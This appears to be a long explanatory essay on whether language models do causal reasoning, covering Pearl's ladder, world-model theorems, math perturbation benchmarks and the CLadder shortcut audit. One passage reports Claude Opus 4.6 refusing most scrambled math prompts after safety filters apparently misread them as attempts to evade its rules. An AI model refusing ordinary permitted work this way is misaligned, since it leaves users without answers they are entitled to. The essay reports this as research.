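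P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₛ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s*)

The formula takes the recovery rate for each degree of severity and weights it by how common that severity is among all patients. The ordinary rate for treated patients weights it by how common it is among the treated, 80% of whom are severe. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and treating nobody gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. Treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 percentage points. (It is a coincidence that 0.70 is also the recovery rate of the untreated patients in the records.)

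The error can also go the other way and make a harmful drug look helpful. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. The patients who normally get the drug tend to have a natural resistance to the disease, which raises their survival rate. Giving the drug to everyone would cut survival from 40% to 25%.

Counterfactuals are at the top of the ladder. They are written P(*Yₓ* | *X* = *x′*, *Y* = *y′*), which is the probability that *Y* would have occurred if *X* had been *x*, given that *X* was in fact *x′* and the outcome was *y′*. For example, how many of the patients who went untreated and did not recover would treatment have saved? No trial can answer this, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. But someone who knows the equations can calculate the answer by keeping each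 patient's background numbers and changing only *X*. Of 1,000 patients, 150 go untreated and fail to recover, 70 of them severe and 80 mild. Treatment would have saved the 20 severe patients with *U*₃ between 0.3 and 0.5 and the 40 mild ones with *U*₃ between 0.8 and 0.9, or 40% of the 150.

### Why more data would not help

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that data from a lower level of the ladder almost never determine the answers to questions at a higher one. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its lower-level facts fixed all its higher-level ones would be zero. A bigger sample doesn't help, because different models can produce exactly the same data.

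The clinic could have obtained the same records if it had treated half its patients at random and recorded severity a week later, and the treatment itself made the disease severe. Suppose 80% of the treated patients became severe, against 20% of the others. The records would still contain 400 treated severe patients and 100 treated mild ones, with the same number of recoveries in each group. In this case, however, treatment lowers recovery from 70% to 58%, and anyone who adjusted for severity would recommend a harmful drug. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing whether severity or treatment came first, which the records do not show.

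Even a perfect trial does not determine counterfactuals. If we change the last equation so that a treated patient still recovers when *U*₃ < *r* but an untreated one recovers when *U*₃ > 1 − *r*, every recovery rate stays the same, both in the records and in any trial. But treatment would now have saved 130 of the 150 patients instead of 60, and it harms some patients who would have recovered without it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes an extreme case that can be read as a drug trial. Half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and half recover only if they do not. A trial would find no effect on the recovery rate, although the drug determines whether each patient recovers.

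One can get around the theorem by making assumptions. The clinic's records gave the right answer once we assumed that severity came first and nothing else mattered, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Ibeling and Icard mention that if every relation is linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and the background variables are independent, observation alone is enough to recover the whole model. But they proved that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to get counterfactuals from experiments in general. If treatment never harms anyone, 40% is the right answer for the untreated patients, but no trial could confirm that assumption. People usually take such assumptions from what they already know about medicine, while a language model would have to find them in its text.

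### Pearl's argument and what text contains

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that a system that learns passively, by optimizing some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data", stays on the lowest level of the ladder, whatever that property is. Next-word prediction seems to fit this description exactly, since the training penalty depends only on the text. In a related article, Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

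A difficulty for this argument is that text differs from a table of measurements. A model trained on the clinic's list of treatments and recoveries, without the severity column, would learn that treated patients do worse and could learn nothing more about the drug. A model trained on medical journals might read that a randomized trial found recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 55% without. That sentence reports the result of an intervention, even though the model only reads it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper are not merely observational for its readers. Text also contains the assumptions that the adjustment formula needs, for instance that doctors reserve a certain drug for the most severe cases.

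In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text can supply causal facts, which they describe as a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, but they deny that this makes language models causal. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. A scientist could establish this from measurements on many mountains, whereas a language model gets it from Wikipedia. They describe the language model's position with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables include causal facts about other structural causal models. Because people write that altitude lowers temperature, the words appear together in text, and a system that learns only which words appear together can give the right causal answer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that all of the models' causal successes come about this way, which would explain why the models are sometimes wrong, since people also write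 false causal claims.

This objection proves less than the paper's title suggests. Most people who know that mountains are cold read it or heard it from someone, and few have measured how temperature changes with altitude. If people could not gain causal knowledge this way, they would have very little of it. The paper's formal criterion is also less strict than its conclusion. It counts a system as causal with respect to a question if the system can answer with the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from.

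The parrot argument is stronger for new cases. A system that can only recite could explain why mountains are cold, but it could not work out whether an unstudied solvent is making factory workers ill. Willig and colleagues argued that nobody should expect "any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess" from language models. Lampinen and colleagues quoted this prediction and tested it.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

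Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an artificial world of five variables, A to E, and linked them with a new random causal structure in every round. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others moved. It then received a target variable and made whatever change would push it highest. A small neural network learned purely by imitating records of the expert's actions. D never affected E in those records, even indirectly.

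The researchers then let the network act for itself in worlds where D had the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found a link that had never appeared in its training, and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round, it learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

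Another experiment tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to alter objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could apply the method when the third feature was the deciding one, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

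These results refute the claim that passive training must leave a system on the level of observation. They are also consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the networks found new causes by intervening, and a follow-up test showed that watching the variables was not enough. It is unclear how far the results extend to language models, because the worlds were tiny, the expert's technique was flawless and the network chose from a short list of experiments. Someone investigating the solvent would have no such list and would first have to think of age as a possible explanation. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones.

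Developers now provide such training through reinforcement learning. Changing a line of code and running the program again is an intervention, and Bareinboim and colleagues put reinforcement learning on the level of action. Pearl's premise therefore no longer describes the leading models, though his conclusion could still be true. But a model learns the effects of its actions only where it acts, which is mostly in code and mathematics. Running a program thousands of times teaches it a lot about programs but nothing directly about solvents. The habit of changing one thing at a time might carry over to other subjects, as it did in the five-variable worlds, but the theory does not guarantee it.

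### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems from Google DeepMind show what a system must have learned, given what it can do, whereas the arguments above all concern what a system could learn from its training data.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, whose payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that if regret is zero under every such change, and under every random mixture of them, the complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. If regret is small but not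 zero, the reconstructed model is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

The clinic example shows roughly how the proof works. A forecaster has to guess whether an unseen patient will recover, and wins the same amount for a correct guess either way. With probability *q*, the clinic will treat the patient regardless of severity, and otherwise something will prevent recovery. The chance of recovery is then 0.70*q*. A perfect forecaster starts guessing "recovers" when this passes one half, which happens at *q* = 0.714. An onlooker who sees only the guesses can divide 0.5 by 0.714 to get 0.70, the recovery rate if everyone were treated. If the clinic withholds treatment instead, the guess switches at *q* = 0.909, which gives a recovery rate of 0.55. The difference between the two rates, 0.15, is the effect of the treatment.

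Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent moves between states by taking actions, and P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate δ bounds how far it falls short of an ideal agent, so if δ is 0.1, it achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the ideal agent would. From its choices alone, one can then build an estimate P̂ whose error has a limit:

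|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and about 0.07 when it can handle 101. An agent therefore needs an accurate world model to succeed at long plans, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the maximum error for 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

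The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can perform perfectly while its behavior reveals nothing about how its environment works. This is some reason to treat success on METR's long tasks as better evidence of a world model than success on short exam questions, although METR's tasks do not meet the theorem's conditions.

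A world model of this kind can still lack causal knowledge. If two variables always change at the same moment, an agent can pursue any goal in its familiar environment without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only when someone interferes with one of them. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

The theorems rule out one view of how AGI might work, that a system could become reliable across all sorts of changes through shortcuts alone, without learning what causes what. They don't establish that any existing language model has learned this. Both show only that an agent has a causal model if it is capable enough, and people disagree about whether language models are. The 2024 theorem requires good decisions under every change to every relevant variable. Knowing that a language model met that standard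 would probably be enough to trust it with new work even without the theorem, but no benchmark covers more than a small fraction of those changes.

The theorems have other strict conditions. The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others. The 2025 theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. A shop that is losing customers doesn't meet these conditions, because its owner cannot see what the customers are thinking. Strict competence may matter less than the theorem suggests. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the proof shows only that one can extract a model from the agent's choices. Researchers who look for world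 models inside trained networks have to establish separately whether the agent uses the model to plan.

Richens and Everitt point out that no amount of training can supply a causal model that the training data leave undetermined. By their theorem, an agent without that model cannot be robust. No text contains the answer for the new solvent, so a language model would have to get the missing comparison by running it or by asking the factory to run it.

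## Experiments that alter familiar questions

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that cope with every change to their surroundings, but no experiment can test every change. A perturbation test checks one change by altering a familiar question and comparing accuracy before and after. Most of these tests use school mathematics because researchers can change the numbers and calculate the new answer exactly.

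### One problem in several versions

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) use this problem in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* to show how their program writes new versions. The row with new numbers is theirs, and the other rows illustrate changes that other researchers make.

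| What changes | Altered problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 friends in April, half as many clips in May | 72 |
| Names | Omar sells badges | 72 |
| Wording | May's sales come to 50% of April's | 72 |
| Irrelevant detail | Five of the April clips are slightly smaller than the rest | 72 |
| Typing | Natalia "sodl" clips to 48 "freinds" | 72 |
| Format | Every word is spelled backwards, and an instruction explains this | 72 |
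| Numbers | 30 friends in April, a fifth as many clips in May | 36 |
| The situation | 48 friends buy a clip in April, half of them return it in May, and the question is how many clips stay sold | 24 |

If a model had memorized 72 as the answer to the question about Natalia, it would pass every version whose answer is still 72. It would fail a version with new numbers, which keeps the method but changes the answer. The last row shows the converse design, in which the researcher changes something that matters and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. A model that adds because questions like this usually end in addition would seem robust on the other versions but would answer 72 again when asked about returns.

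### Two tests from 2024

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Google's small Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), fell from 87% to about 79%. GPT-4o stayed at about 95%.

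A variant called GSM-NoOp added a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost about 17. The Apple researchers concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning. The small kiwis should be counted because the question asks how many Oliver has, although a reader might take the remark about size as a hint to leave them out, since school problems rarely contain an unneeded number.

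In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked language models a short question. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Most models usually got it wrong, and the best, GPT-4o, was right only about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy also varied widely when the researchers changed the numbers of brothers and sisters, although this does not make the problem harder. The models did well on easier questions about the same kind of family, so the errors did not come from trouble reading the sentence or counting siblings.

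The first reasoning models did far better on the sibling question, although Nezhurina's group still found uneven accuracy on variants of some related puzzles. Both tests became public in 2024, so newer models may have trained on them, and a high score on the original questions would now be weak evidence. Later experiments that make the same kinds of change are more informative. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant facts to GSM8K questions and found that the larger models mostly ignored them. Changing the numbers in the questions still reduced nearly every model's accuracy by around 10%.

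### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious test from Apple, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping two sets of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. A program checked every move, so a plausible but invalid solution got no credit.

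The Apple researchers compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, that happened at around ten disks. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models also started writing less reasoning, though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers interpreted these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on how well such models can reason.

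The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but some of its objections were serious. Some of the river puzzles have no solution, because under the rules six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted the models' failure on these puzzles as a failure of reasoning. Lawsen also argued that the larger Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried could write one.

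The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the objection about length is easy to check. The table assumes that each move takes about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and Apple allowed 64,000 tokens. The last two columns show the chance of a flawless solution if the model gets each move right 99.9% or 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99.5% per move |
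|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The limit makes the 15-disk puzzle impossible, but it does not explain failures at 10 disks, where the list of moves would fill only about a sixth of the allowance. A small, constant error rate could explain them. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve more than a quarter of the 8-disk puzzles but almost none of the 10-disk ones, even with the same accuracy on each move. This would also explain why having the algorithm did not help, since the algorithm does not prevent slips, but it would not explain the drop in written reasoning.

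Later experiments supported part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) asked models for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. But they solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Those puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because so many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and the solution is then a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. This is a problem for any test that uses a puzzle's size to measure its difficulty.

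Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), used a small, cheap model to complete a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software asked for each move separately, supplied the rule and the current position each time, and settled disagreements by voting. People had provided the method and split up the work, so the model did not have to plan the solution. The result does show that models can complete long tasks when something catches the errors. The collapse Apple reported was real for models working through a long solution in one attempt, but it is much better evidence that small errors add up than that the models cannot reason. Such errors alone are reason for concern when forecasting month-long AI projects.

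### Frontier and smaller models in 2026

Researchers in 2026 had much stronger models to test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading commercial models and five open-weight ones, whose published parameters let anyone run them. It used problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and altered them in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling each word backwards, mixing two problems together or winding the text through a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the models received instructions for undoing each change.

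Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typing errors into one word in ten, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent characters. They tested four small open-weight models, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, altered the chain of thought instead of the question. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution, sometimes with a wrong sum in it, and asked them to finish it. Barker and colleagues changed the numbers in school problems and tested three open-weight models.

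| Change | Leading or large models | Smaller or open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 13 changes of format, AIME (Golikov and colleagues) | Average loss of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss of up to 54% |
| Swapped characters, GSM8K (Zhu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 lost 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it | 20 to 28 points |
| Wrong sum in a partial solution, GSM8K (Aravindan and Kejriwal) | 0 to 8 points | 25 to 58 points |
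| New numbers, GSM8K (Barker and colleagues) | Not tested | 12 to 26 points, by the researchers' measure |

The large figure for Claude comes from its refusal to answer most of the prompts with scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules. The refusals are not evidence about Claude's mathematical ability, though a user with an oddly formatted document would still get no answer.

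The open-weight models in that study handled substituted words fairly well. They did worst when a change broke words into single characters, where two of them scored zero. Language models read text in tokens rather than letters, so scrambled letters are especially hard for them. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems was 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid but only 65% when it snaked up and down the columns. A model has to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics, and an answer that ran past 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model couldn't decode the text or used too many tokens doing so.

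Golikov and colleagues removed that complication by giving models several ordinary problems in a row and scoring only the last one. All five open-weight models, including one with 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models lost less accuracy. In some of the open-weight models, the researchers also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. In the middle and later layers, 10 to 16.5% of it still went to the earlier problems. Distraction is therefore a plausible cause, but measuring where attention goes does not prove that it caused the errors.

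Changing the numbers in questions reduced accuracy less than the reported results suggest. Barker and colleagues used only questions that OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, had originally answered correctly, and measured every drop from 100%. GPT-OSS got 94% of the original GSM8K sample right, so it would probably have missed a few of the selected questions on a second try even with the original numbers. The other two models never scored 100% on those questions. DeepSeek's model answered 83% of the full original sample and 81% of the altered set correctly, and Google's Gemma 4 answered 81% and 74%. The two sets differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests drops of about 2 and 7 points rather than the reported 19 and 26. On two collections of shorter, simpler problems, all three models scored above 96% with the new numbers.

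In the typing study, swapping two characters can turn Natalia's 48 friends into 84. The correct answer to the question as typed is then 126, but the study still counts 72 as correct. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody could recover the original number from the text. In the open-weight models, 77% of correct answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it affected only words. The 33% is a real weakness, since people read "freinds" without difficulty. Inserting "um" and "you know" did almost no harm, so the models aren't sensitive to untidy prose in general.

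Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning switched on. With only 100 questions per task, the gap on GSM8K could be chance. But neighbouring-key errors gave a similar result across all four tasks, lowering scores by an average of 15 points with reasoning and 9 without. Zhu and colleagues think that a long chain of thought may carry an early misreading through more steps. Another possibility is that the model more often used corrupted numbers as written when reasoning was on, so its answers were marked wrong even though they followed the question. Corrupting only the words and leaving the numbers intact would help to decide between these explanations.

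The planted errors give the clearest contrast between small and large models. In one problem, the partial solution contained the line 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the sum, noted that the solution contained a typo and got the right answer. The two smallest models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, lost more than 50 points. Irrelevant remarks in the partial solution lowered no large model's score by more than one point. As the Tower of Hanoi showed, a model doing a long task needs to catch its mistakes, so the large models' handling of planted errors is one of the more encouraging results for near-term forecasts, although these problems involve only arithmetic, where mistakes are easy to see.

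### Changes that ought to matter

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu and colleagues used software to turn each GSM8K question into a short program, alter the program, run it to get the new answer and put the change back into English. Some versions ended with a statement that revised an earlier fact, such as how many eggs a character uses for muffins, so the model had to replace that fact and work out the consequences. Accuracy was well below that on questions where only the numbers had changed, and results were much the same for altered code and causal questions.

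A revision usually adds a step, so the revised questions might have been harder for that reason alone. But when the researchers compared questions with the same number of steps, models still did worse on the revised ones. They even found revised questions with three steps harder than original questions with seven. People also checked 50 examples of each kind of change and found at most 7% faulty, too few to account for the result. Accuracy rose for most models when the prompt included worked examples of both original and revised questions, so part of the problem was that models weren't using an ability they had. The main tests included models up to o1, which was more robust than the others on these arithmetic questions.

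A researcher can also remove the information that the answer depends on. If a model keeps getting the answer right, something is wrong with the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a study from November, did this with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted every noun and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

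*R* = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% therefore keeps about 65% of its advantage.

On MNLI, an older benchmark, models that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their advantage when all nouns were removed from the questions. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool AI models, they kept only 14 to 29%. Memorization could explain this if the models had seen MNLI in training and recognized the damaged questions. MNLI also contains shortcuts. Its writers often used words such as "not" and "never" in false statements, so a model can do better than chance by looking for those words, which remain after the nouns are removed.

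To decide between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a set of 368 new items from recent text that no model could have seen. Some followed MNLI's style, and others avoided its telltale words. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the items without telltale words. Because the models could not have memorized the new items, this is strong evidence that the apparent robustness came from shortcuts. It does not show that the models were unable to do the task, since they got 93 to 98% of the items without telltale words right when the text was intact.

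Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in the study, kept a similar share of its advantage on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%). It may rely less on the shortcuts in MNLI, but like every other model, it kept more of its advantage on the new MNLI-style items than on the others. One model tested on 400 questions per benchmark is too little evidence to generalize about reasoning models.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

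A model may lose accuracy on an altered question because it had memorized the original answer, because the new question is harder or difficult to read, because it refuses to answer, or because it cannot do the reasoning. Researchers can separate most of these explanations with the right comparisons. Changing the numbers exposes memorized answers, provided the arithmetic does not become harder. Matching the number of steps, as *RE-IMAGINE* did, helps rule out extra difficulty, and refusals are easy to count separately.

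Zhu and colleagues tested whether strange text itself lowers models' scores by adding typing errors to problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Errors in the relevant part lowered the open-weight models' scores by 21 points, while the same amount of damage in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by about 2.5. The errors did harm mainly by obscuring information needed to solve the problems.

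With these controls applied, the best evidence of a real reasoning gap comes from the sibling question and the revised questions in *RE-IMAGINE*, both tested mainly on models that are now old. The 2026 studies add good evidence that small models often miss errors and that changes in format easily disrupt open-weight models of various sizes. Some of those open-weight models were trained to reason, so such training does not guarantee robustness.

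The small losses on AIME are good evidence that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not depend on how a math problem looks on the page, but weaker evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems. The problems and answers from both contests were public before either model came out, and Golikov and colleagues kept every answer the same, so a model could have undone the scrambling, recognized the problem and recalled the solution. Barker and colleagues changed the answers but did not test these models. A better test would change a quantity in each AIME problem so that the published answer became wrong, then measure whether GPT-5.4 still lost only 3%.

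## Tests of causal inference and what high scores on them mean

Causal questions can have exact answers if each one supplies the causal structure and the probabilities. Researchers have written many thousands of such questions. The best models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly on CLadder, the best-known test of this kind. However, an audit found that a simple statistical program can score 87% on it without doing any causal reasoning.

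### From causal facts to causal calculation

Some early tests mainly measured knowledge of facts. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models several causal tasks, including deciding which of two quantities causes the other. The causal parrots argument fits this task well, since a model that has read that temperature falls with altitude can name the cause without working it out. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) describe two readings of GPT-4's large lead over smaller models on causal tests. Some researchers thought that causal inference emerges as models grow, and others that larger models are just better at matching patterns.

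*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark meant to test causal inference separately from causal knowledge. Each of its more than 200,000 items gives some correlations and a causal claim, and the model decides whether the claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then C must be an effect of both, because if C caused either of them, A and B would also correlate. But a correlation between A and B alone does not imply that A causes B.

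Several models did poorly on this task. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues improved five models' results by asking them a fixed series of smaller questions, one for each step of a standard algorithm for finding causal structure. The gains held when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. As with the million-move Tower of Hanoi, people had supplied the method, so the models only had to carry out the steps.

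### How CLadder writes a question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. It covers all three levels of Pearl's ladder, and software writes the questions. The clinic whose doctors mostly treat severe cases can illustrate the procedure:

1. The software picks a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. At the clinic, severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery.
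2. It picks one of ten types of question, such as the average effect of a treatment.
3. It sets the probabilities, such as a 50% recovery rate for severe patients who get the treatment.
4. A program applies the rules of causal inference to calculate the answer. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 70% and treating nobody gives 55%, so treatment helps.
5. A template puts the graph and the probabilities into English and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether treatment will increase the chance of recovery.

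Xu and colleagues explain that a model has to work out the causal structure from the English text and then calculate the answer. Some of the stories defy common sense, such as one in which ear shape affects tar deposits in the lungs, and others use invented words such as "zory" and "gwet". The right answer depends only on the causal structure and the numbers, so knowing facts about smoking should not help.

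*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) reports GPT-4's original results and tests two open-weight reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Guessing would score about 50%. CausalCoT, a prompt from the original study, takes the model through the steps of a causal calculation.

| Model | Observation | Action | Counterfactual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 63% | 63% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-4, CausalCoT | 83% | 67% | 62% | 70% |
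| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 91% | 77% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 94% | 90% | 72% | 84% |
| Qwen3 after debating DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 94% | 80% | 89% |

In the debates, one model answered and the other checked the answer for mistakes. If they disagreed, they exchanged arguments for up to four rounds. Debate helped most with counterfactual questions, which were the hardest for both models.

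Some of the higher reported scores come from a much smaller sample. *CausalEval* (2024) gives 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 92.2% for o3-mini, compared with 94.8% for people. According to Vamosi, the models answered 100 questions, and the people were three graduate students. A single pass through 100 questions cannot produce 92.2%, so o3-mini must have given more than 100 answers. With 100 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 92% on the small sample, compared with 78% on the full set. Vamosi suggests that the sample may have contained too many easy questions, or that the earlier study used a larger version of the model.

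Newer models do reach such scores on large samples. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's software to generate 9,866 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right with reasoning on and 81.4% with it off.

### How far a shortcut can go

Clarke and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to know what such a score proves. New questions prevent a model from reciting memorized answers, but the same software generates the new questions and the old ones, so a model that has seen enough CLadder questions might learn the patterns the software tends to produce.

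Many questions about average effects give the chance of the outcome first without the treatment and then with it. A model can answer by comparing those two numbers and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. It can ignore the causal graph and all the other numbers, of which there may be five. This rule is nearly always right on CLadder's questions about average effects.

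At the clinic, comparing 70% with 58% would wrongly suggest that treatment does harm. The rule works on CLadder because few of its questions have this kind of disagreement between the simple comparison and the causal calculation.

Yu and Zhou reproduce one of the exceptions, an absurd question about whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Patients assigned to a drug are more likely than other patients to have low cholesterol (76% against 71%) and much less likely to have a sister (8% against 48%). Comparing only the cholesterol rates gives yes, but the right answer is no. If the drug assignment can affect cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, then the share with low cholesterol must have risen because fewer patients had a sister. The question can't be answered correctly without using this causal structure.

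To see how well such patterns together could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase" or "not". The forest scored 87% on questions it wasn't trained on. The table compares it with two language models with reasoning switched on.

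| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

A score of 95% looks much less impressive compared with 87% than with 50%. But on counterfactuals with fixed rules, the forest did no better than guessing, while both language models scored above 93%. The patterns the forest found therefore cannot explain those scores, although the language models may have found other patterns.

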